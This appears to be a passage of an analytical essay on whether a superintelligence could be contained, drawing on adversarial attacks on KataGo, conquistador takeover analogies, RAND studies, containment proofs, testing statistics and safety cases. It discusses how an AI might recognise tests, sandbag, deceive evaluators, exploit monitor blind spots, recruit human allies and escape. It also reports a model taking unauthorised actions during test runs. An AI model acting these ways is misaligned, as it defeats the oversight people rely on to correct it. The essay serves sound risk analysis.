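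The gap looks different in Go, a board game in which players surround territory with black and white stones. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human player, beat the superhuman program KataGo 2–1 after starting with two extra stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the match needed a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best AI on level terms. According to 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, Shin had five hours for the last game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Two stones is a substantial handicap between professionals, but a modest one given that programs have had ten years to improve since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. One plausible explanation is that KataGo is already near perfect play, where extra skill is worth very few stones. That fits Grace's point that some tasks leave little room above human level.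 We don't know whether war and politics have a similar ceiling, and it seems unlikely that humans are already close to it.

### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

Shin won by playing Go very well, but weak players have won too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. One of these "adversaries" won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs.

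The team trained an adversary by having it play an enormous number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. While planning, the adversary could query KataGo's neural network to see what it would do in any position. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team then gave KataGo a rule against such passes and ran the training again. The second adversary lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo failed to recognise that the group was in danger until the adversary captured all of it.

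The ring attack won 72% of games against KataGo even when KataGo looked ahead through 10 million positions per move, far more than it needed to be superhuman. The attack took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts could learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer and outside researchers then tried to repair the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each repaired program. The first, by KataGo's developer, added examples of the attack to the program's training games. The second trained attacker and defender over nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a quite different type, in case the old design was to blame.

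| Repair | Positions the repaired program examined per move | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
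| New type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so they do not show how one attack weakens as the defender searches more positions. The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions a move, though a separate adversary with more training did better. Defending against any one known attack also took few resources, but the next attack was usually a variation on the ring that any amateur would have handled correctly. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that the attacks on the nine-round defender and on the new type of network still depend on a ring-shaped group.

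So a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. This is a real point in the sceptic's favour, because the usual argument for pessimism assumes that a superintelligence would be strong at everything. A superintelligence trained by roughly similar methods might well have a similar weakness. If so, the analogy with Kasparov is too simple.

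It is much harder to see how humanity would use such a weakness. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that never changed, free access to its network and the chance to lose as many games as they liked. A developer could have most of that while a superintelligence was still in the laboratory, and searching for weaknesses then would be well worth doing. Once the AI was loose, people would have few chances to experiment, and one failed attempt could reveal the weakness to an opponent able to fix it. Tseng and colleagues found that known attacks are easy to block, which would then favour the AI. A superintelligence might also understand its own weaknesses, as KataGo cannot.

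The result also weakens the case for containment. People would probably use AI systems to watch a superintelligence, and those systems could have blind spots that ordinary tests don't reveal. The superintelligence would then be the adversary searching for them. Tseng and colleagues think a full defence of Go programs may be possible with a large enough collection of attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They expect open-ended applications to be even harder to defend, because Go has only one board and a short list of legal moves.

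### The fall of the Aztec and Inca empires

History includes factors that games leave out, such as allies, surprise, disease and fear, and tiny forces have sometimes brought down very large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, fell in August 1521. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, discussed these conquests in the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He reasoned that if a few hundred people with moderately better technology and more relevant experience could take over regions with millions of inhabitants, an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

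Epidemics that the Spaniards neither planned nor understood contributed greatly to their conquests of Mexico and Peru. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox reached the city that autumn. It killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the population, who had no immunity, before Cortés came back to besiege them. In Peru an epidemic in the 1520s, which many historians identify as smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac. Two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war over the succession, and the war had barely ended when Pizarro arrived.

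Local allies mattered at least as much. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought Cortés and then joined him. By the final siege, fewer than a thousand Spaniards were fighting alongside tens of thousands of indigenous troops, who also supplied food, porters and knowledge of the country. Pizarro likewise found support among Huáscar's faction and peoples the Incas had recently conquered. The historian Matthew Restall emphasizes these alliances in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and calls the story of a handful of Europeans defeating an empire a myth. It is more accurate to say that the Spaniards tipped the balance in wars among the people already there and ended up ruling them.

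That weakens the precedent, because a few hundred Spaniards alone would have lost, as they did in 1520. But it also strengthens it, because an AI could look for allies too, and it would find plenty of rivalries. The Tlaxcalans made a reasonable choice given what they knew, and they received privileges for it, but they and their enemies became subjects of the same foreign crown. Humanity's total strength is a poor guide to its chances if some people would fight for the AI, or stand aside because they expected others to suffer.

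Kokotajlo's third case helps separate the effect of disease from the other causes of European conquest. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal, with forces of about a thousand Portuguese, against people who had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Better ships and guns, experience and local help were enough. The comparison is imperfect because Albuquerque took ports, not the interior of a continent.

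A larger problem is that Cortés and Pizarro are the famous successes, so looking only at them exaggerates how often small forces win. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition fought Maya forces on the Yucatán coast and lost about half its men. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 people, of whom four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. But these failures are not reassuring either. If one expedition in twenty had succeeded, that 5% rate would still be fifty times the 0.1% ceiling, and other peoples' victories did not give the Aztecs and Incas a second chance.

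The most useful part of the conquests to study may be how they began. Moctezuma let Cortés's men into the capital as guests, and Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro with a largely unarmed retinue. Neither ruler knew what the Spaniards intended, and Atahualpa had apparently heard nothing of events in Mexico. By the time the danger was obvious, each ruler was a hostage. People today have at least read the warnings about AI, but they are also letting it in on a far larger scale than Moctezuma let in the Spaniards, because it is useful.

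In other respects the conquistadors are a bad model for a superintelligence. They were no smarter than the people they fought, so their conquests don't show how much a large advantage in intelligence would add. They could eat local food, and ships kept bringing reinforcements from a society that could replace its losses. An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, which humans currently provide. Until that changes, an AI could not simply get rid of the people it had beaten, though it could force them to work, as the Spaniards did.

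### RAND's studies of extinction and of rogue AI

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, tests the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team looked for a counterexample involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate alteration of the climate. They drew on published research and RAND specialists, and used a structured, qualitative analysis to try to determine what each threat would require.

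The team found that killing everyone would be very hard. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so some would probably survive even an enormous disaster. The team judged that nuclear war would probably fall short of extinction. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens or changes to the climate, but thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of important physical systems, get help from people or hide its actions from them, and be able to keep itself running after humans were gone. Extinction is therefore unlikely to happen by accident, and it would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

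RAND's study is probably the most careful case for optimism in the literature, and it deserves weight against the claim that a hostile AI would quickly kill everybody. But it supports the bet much less than it may seem to, partly because extinction is only one form of defeat. An AI that depended on humans to run power stations would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive, and could still permanently take away their control over the future. It would not need to reach the last survivors, which RAND found to be the hardest problem. A disaster that left a few million people in scattered settlements would not count as extinction either, but those people would be in no position to resist. People also compiled the study's list of threats, and a superintelligence might find others.

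A second RAND paper by Vermeer, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers the sceptics' favourite reply, that people could pull the plug. It supposes that an AI has already escaped its operators' control and is running on computers around the world, so there is no single plug to pull. It examines three options: using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and deploying special-purpose software, including other AI systems, to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.

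None of these options looks dependable. Electromagnetic pulses could wreck the electricity supply that billions of people rely on, and might still not destroy every machine the AI was using. Shutting down the whole internet would require many governments and companies to act together, and the network's builders wanted it to keep working when parts of it failed. Software that hunts the AI would do less damage if it worked, but it would have to match an opponent that might be more capable, and the software itself might become hard to control. Vermeer concludes that the existing options are few and poor, and that governments should do much more work on them in advance.

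The paper covers only a selection of measures, and better ones may exist. An AI in one data centre, with an operator who has noticed the problem, is also a far easier target than the one the paper assumes. But the global options would themselves do harm. Unlike chess players, leaders would have to decide whether to cut off their own countries' power or communications on evidence that might be ambiguous. The AI would have every reason to keep it ambiguous, and a government that waited for certainty could lose the less harmful options.

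## Can anyone show beforehand that containment will hold?

Because the options for stopping a superintelligence that is already loose are few and poor, the cautious version of the bet depends on keeping it contained. A developer would need good evidence that the barriers will hold before switching the system on, because a failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. Mathematical proof would be the best evidence, and testing the next best. Developers also write safety cases, long documents that argue from the available evidence that a system is safe enough.

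### A checker for every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that perfect containment is impossible in principle. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of what questions a computer can always answer. It starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever on any given input.

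In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. Someone could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If the checker's output is yes, the new program loops forever, and if the output is no, the new program halts. Given its own text, the new program therefore halts exactly when the checker's output is no. The checker is wrong in this case, so no perfect checker can exist.

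Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always gives the right answer to the question of whether R will harm humans. The proof that no such procedure exists has five steps:

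1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an explicit harmful action.
3. T harms nobody while it runs, because it is cut off from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if T halts, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and the answer "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
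5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The argument doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it from harm to containment by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run and can take harmful actions. Perfect containment would then require a procedure that cannot exist.

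The result is correct, but it rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A developer needs the answer for one program, and can try to design that program so that the answer is easy to find. Many individual programs obviously halt, and people have settled some very hard cases too, but even very small programs can be extremely hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. In 2016 mathematicians believed that about 40 machines with five working states would never stop, but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. With one more state, some machines run for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before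 they stop, and many cases remain open.

A checker also doesn't have to determine whether every program is harmful. It could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, which would reject some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. A checker that rejects everything would meet this standard but be useless, so the practical question is whether one could approve a program as capable as a superintelligence.

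The theorem also relies on programs that may run forever. If operators cut off every program after a fixed number of steps, they can always find out whether it halts within that limit by running it. But running it may be the only way to find out, and a checker is meant to give the answer without running the superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that mathematicians can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence would not be restricted in this way, because people want it for problems like epidemics and climate change, and it would need powerful sensors and a great deal of information about the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove a superintelligence harmless, but a weaker reason to doubt proofs about the barriers around it. Step 3 of the argument already assumes that a program in isolation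 harms nobody. A proof that no program could send data out of a particular machine would also hold for a superintelligence, without anyone having to predict its behavior. However, a system that helps with epidemics has to communicate with people, so its operators would have to leave some way for data to get out.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. He accepts that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe can be completely verifiable, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be. He concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never completely safe, and that this isn't good enough when everyone's survival is at stake. Complete safety seems too strict a standard, because no bridge or aircraft meets it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that the phones are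 harmless. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.1%, the lack of a perfect guarantee doesn't settle whether the actual risk is above or below that.

### Proofs about one design

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It used to be so slow that specialists needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps a computer's programs separate.

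AI has made this much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had "fuzz tests", programs that feed them huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether anything breaks. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the software met them. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

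According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that, for 239 entry points to the libraries, the test program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Work on the proofs also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report.

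A developer need not trust whoever writes a proof, which helps the case for containment. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker, a small program that people have also verified, will reject any invalid proof. Even a possibly hostile AI could therefore help prove that its own barriers have no software bugs, provided that people chose the property to be proved and understood it.

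The hard part is choosing which property to prove, and Kleppmann expects this to become true of software in general. "This program does not crash" is easy to state precisely, but "This system will not harm humanity" is not, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything people might do with the system's answers. Anthropic's proofs are about the libraries, and would still hold if an AI with terrible aims were using them. Similarly, a proof that a superintelligence could send messages only to one screen would not show whether the messages might persuade the person reading them.

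The proofs also describe a model of a computer, and real hardware can behave differently. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of processor, under a simplified version of the Linux operating system. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in widely used processors that could expose data even when the software was correct. People also make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that were supposed to have no connection to the open internet but ran with one because someone had set them up wrongly.

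Suppose a superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping, and software bugs accounted for nine-tenths of that risk. Proving the software free of bugs would cut the chance to 0.1%. But nobody knows the real share, and a superintelligence that found no bugs would put more effort into exploiting the hardware and the people. Proof can therefore make containment considerably stronger, but it can't establish that containment as a whole will hold.

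### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing covers the whole arrangement at once, including the hardware, the staff and any mistakes in setting things up. Statistics also gives a simple rule for how much a clean record is worth. Suppose containment fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

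(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, an estimate that comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. "95% confident" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

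If the chance of failure must stay below 0.1% and the system will make only one attempt, 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough. But if the system might make 1,000 attempts, the failure rate for each has to be about one in a million to keep the total near 0.1%, and showing that would take three million trials. At one trial an hour, this would take more than 340 years. Running many copies at once would save time, but copies of the same model might all miss the same way out, or all find it later, so testing a thousand copies could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

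A trial also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. When Anthropic first searched its records for incidents like those in its wrongly connected tests, it missed one from January 2026, which it found in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's filters against dangerous uses, which the company did not notice at the time. When testers find a failure and repair it, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials were of a different system. The repaired system may still fail, as the repaired versions of KataGo did against new adversaries.

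### When the system knows it is a test

The rule of three assumes that the system behaves in the trials as it would in real use. Dice can't tell whether anyone is testing them, but a superintelligence probably could. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while *q* is its failure rate when it thinks the situation is real. Each test then reveals a failure with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, and *n* clean tests show only that

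*q* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If the system recognises none of the tests, the ordinary rule applies, and 300 clean tests show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 10%. At 99%, the tests give no useful limit, because a system that failed 99 times in 100 when it thought the situation was real would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A system that recognises every test can pass any number of them. Testers would also struggle to measure the share of tests a system recognises, because a deceptive system has good reason not to reveal it.

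OpenAI treats test recognition as a practical problem in its current models. Its *How we measure alignment* says the company cannot test a model in every possible situation. It also reports that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously fake to the next.

The same post also has a more reassuring result. Models that reasoned a lot about the tests they were in respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. So a model's recognising a test doesn't always inflate its results, and OpenAI has reason to keep using such tests to compare its models. But the bet has to work even if the superintelligence is hostile, and a hostile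 system would have a strong reason to behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

Testers could partly avoid this problem by telling the system to attack its barriers as hard as it can. It would then matter less whether the system recognised the test, but it might hold back on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Human experts and weaker AIs would probably make an honest effort, but barriers that hold against them may not hold against a superintelligence. The Go program KataGo, for example, had an excellent record against strong humans before researchers trained another AI to beat it.

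### Are safe tests informative?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues used these worries to argue against building some agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Such an agent could have a reason to remove humans from control if they might interfere with its goal, for example by withholding the reward it was trained to maximise. A tester could find out whether it would do so by giving it a real opportunity to take control, but a dangerous agent might succeed. If the tester gave it no real opportunity, a capable agent might realise this and behave well until it had one. Because a test would therefore be either unsafe or uninformative, Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources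 needed to build them.

A test could avoid both problems if it offered a fake opportunity that the agent believed was real. That works quite well on systems that are easy to fool. But a superintelligence would be better than people at noticing inconsistencies, and they would have to fool it every time. If it tried to escape in one convincing test, that single failure can be enough to cancel a launch. People would learn much less from a long series of passes, because the system could be safe or could have seen through every test.

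In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) criticises the tests that companies run before releasing their models. OpenAI's original framework, for instance, rated each model on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and took the worst of the four ratings as the model's overall risk. Häggström's most basic complaint is that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. For many months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, users kept discovering abilities that nobody had known about.

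His objection about deception is more serious for the bet. Test results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. He calls the procedure largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. This goes a little too far, because a model can be too limited to keep up a deception. Testers may be able to show this using tasks that it has no reason to fail deliberately, and they can then trust its other results more. Tests also do some good whenever a model fails one, which is why Bostrom's model of launch decisions includes them. But nobody could honestly say that a superintelligence was too limited to deceive its testers, so the objection applies to it almost fully.

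Häggström also points out that testing a model means letting people use it, so the testers would be the first people a dangerously persuasive model could persuade. There is already some evidence that tests can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Each of 3,000 trials of a superintelligence would therefore give it an opportunity to get out, so containment would already have to be very good for anyone to measure it safely.

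### Only one chance?

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working when it matters most. In Kraus's account, they distinguish an AI that developers can safely test, because even its worst failure would not kill everyone, from one whose failure could, and the two operate under different conditions. A hostile AI that is too weak to win has little reason to try, so the first system able to defeat humanity would be the first real test of containment. If containment failed, there would be no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars. Yampolskiy likewise writes that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

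Engineers do sometimes succeed the first time, as NASA did when it landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976. But its engineers knew a good deal about gravity and the Martian atmosphere, and they faced no adversary looking for weaknesses in the spacecraft. Earlier Soviet landers had failed without harming anyone on Earth, so trying again was always possible.

Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why there should be such a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to win. He suspects they assume that machine intelligence will jump once it crosses some threshold, as human intelligence jumped past that of chimpanzees. Without a jump, each generation of AI would be only a little more capable than one developers already understood, and they could use each generation to make the next safer.

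More researchers now seem to share this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the belief that humanity must succeed on the first attempt has been waning, although Yudkowsky still holds it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with the models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects people to have many chances to fail and learn, because progress has been smooth and new models are too expensive for one to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Both mainly discuss alignment, but gradual progress would help containment in the same way. If each generation were only slightly better at escaping than the last, people would probably see clumsy attempts before they faced a skilful one.

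Gradual progress makes the single-chance argument much weaker but doesn't eliminate it. Even if progress were smooth, some system would be the first with a good chance of winning, and all the evidence about it would come from systems with a worse chance. That evidence would be more useful if the earlier systems made their attempts openly. Some might, for instance if they expected developers to replace them soon with a successor that had different aims. Patient systems would wait, and their operators would see a long record of good behavior until the attempt.

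Gradual progress can also be fast. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If it takes six months to understand how a model's safeguards fail and to repair them, models will advance about twice as far in that time as they would have at the earlier pace. Kraus's reply is therefore strongest if development is slow enough for people to use what they learn.

### Safety cases

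Proofs and tests each cover only part of the problem, so someone has to judge whether together they show that containment will hold. In other dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, not just show that it has followed general rules.

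A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. For a contained superintelligence, the main claim might be that the chance of defeat in the next year is below 0.1%. The supporting claims might be that the software barriers have no exploitable bugs, that operators would notice an escape attempt, that they could shut the system down in time, and that their list of possible escape routes is complete. Formal verification could support the claim about software, and drills could support the claim about shutdown. It is hard to think of good evidence that the list is complete, and a safety case makes that gap easy to see.

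AI companies have begun to publish something similar. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. Karnofsky was one of the four authors. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

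The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Two of the claims are particularly useful for judging the bet. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The other is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

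Someone who takes the bet cannot rely on the first of those claims, because it concerns the AI's aims. That leaves the second, and "somewhat likely" is far below 999 times in 1,000. Anthropic never meant its argument to rest on safeguards alone, and the safeguards apply to models that are not superintelligent, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But the assessment shows that one of the leading developers has much less confidence in containment than in its evidence about its models' aims. Anthropic also lists reasons the assessment could be wrong, including that its models may have more hidden abilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it believes, and may suddenly gain dangerous abilities as they grow.

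A safety case is most useful when outsiders can criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review.

METR's October review dealt with the August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring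 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, the review is about the best outside evidence available on the safety of current frontier models, and it gives little support to the bet. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence for containment, which has not yet had to stop anything capable of defeating humanity. Limited ability is also the one reason for confidence that by definition would not apply to a superintelligence, and safety arguments based on it can quickly stop holding as models improve.

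Part of it may already be expiring. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning of the dangers of automated AI research.

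## How is the chance of failure estimated, and can a small estimate be trusted?

When engineers cannot measure how often something fails, they break the failure into smaller events, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. Researchers have tried the same with superintelligence. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but it is much harder to find good numbers for the smaller events, and harder still to know whether the calculation has left something out.

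### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a disaster at the top and works down through the events that could bring it about. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for a missile launch system, and the nuclear industry later took it up. An AND gate joins events that must all happen before the event above them can happen. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. For two independent events with probabilities *a* and *b*,

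AND: *a* × *b*

OR: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If both events have a probability of 10%, the AND gate gives 1% and the OR gate gives 19%.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Six conditions have to hold for a catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
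2. Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Requiring all six conditions under the AND gates to hold can make failure unlikely, just as six independent coin tosses all come up heads less than 2% of the time. But someone who takes the bet gives up most of that protection. Building a superintelligence meets the first two conditions, and anyone who doesn't rely on its goals must allow that the fourth and fifth may hold too. On the sixth, Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves only containment as protection.

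The containment branch has two sides. On one side are limits on the AI's growth, which can fail in a fast takeoff that leaves people no time to step in, or in a slow one that gives them some. Either kind of takeoff can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. On the other side are the barriers around the finished superintelligence. These fail if the developers use none, or if the AI escapes from the ones they use. Once a superintelligence exists, the limits on growth have already failed, so the risk comes down to

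P(containment fails) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*

where *c* is the chance that the developers use no containment and *e* is the chance of escape if they do. Suppose the barriers are excellent and *e* is only 0.1%. If there is a 2% chance that the developers leave them out, containment still fails about 2.1% of the time. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might have no means of containing the AI, might think containment would not work, or might want the AI to gain the advantage. Most discussion of containment is about *e*, although *c* could easily be the larger number.

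Barrett and Baum put no probabilities into their tree because they consider many of them too uncertain. They also assume, for the paper, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. For anyone who counts permanent loss of control as defeat, the third condition matters even more, because a failure of containment would then nearly amount to defeat. Several branches end in a box for "other" causes, which makes the tree logically complete, but nobody can estimate the probability of such a cause without some idea of what it is.

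### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If such systems do appear, their goals might lead them to leave people alone ("alignment"), or people might reliably detect and disable the hostile ones ("oversight"). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

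P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(ban fails, given that the plateau failed)
× P(alignment fails, given that both of those failed)
× P(oversight fails, given that all three failed)

The calculation is like tossing up to four biased coins in turn, where the first head saves everyone. Because each probability already supposes that the earlier protections have failed, the formula is valid even if they are not independent. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people, with the chance that each protection succeeds as follows:

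| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" rejects the strong optimist's numbers because each way of surviving faces serious obstacles, and it puts the risk that AI destroys humanity within a few thousand years at 5% or more. "Destroys" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Someone who is 80% confident that extremely powerful AI will never appear still needs to be 75% confident that alignment and oversight together would prevent destruction if it did, to keep the risk down to 5%.

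Only the oversight column applies to the bet, because building a superintelligence rules out both plateaus and the bet does not rely on alignment. The moderate optimist's risk is therefore 50% rather than 6.25%. Even the strong optimist's is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% ceiling. The totals in the table are low because they also multiply in the chances that the plateaus and alignment fail to protect us.

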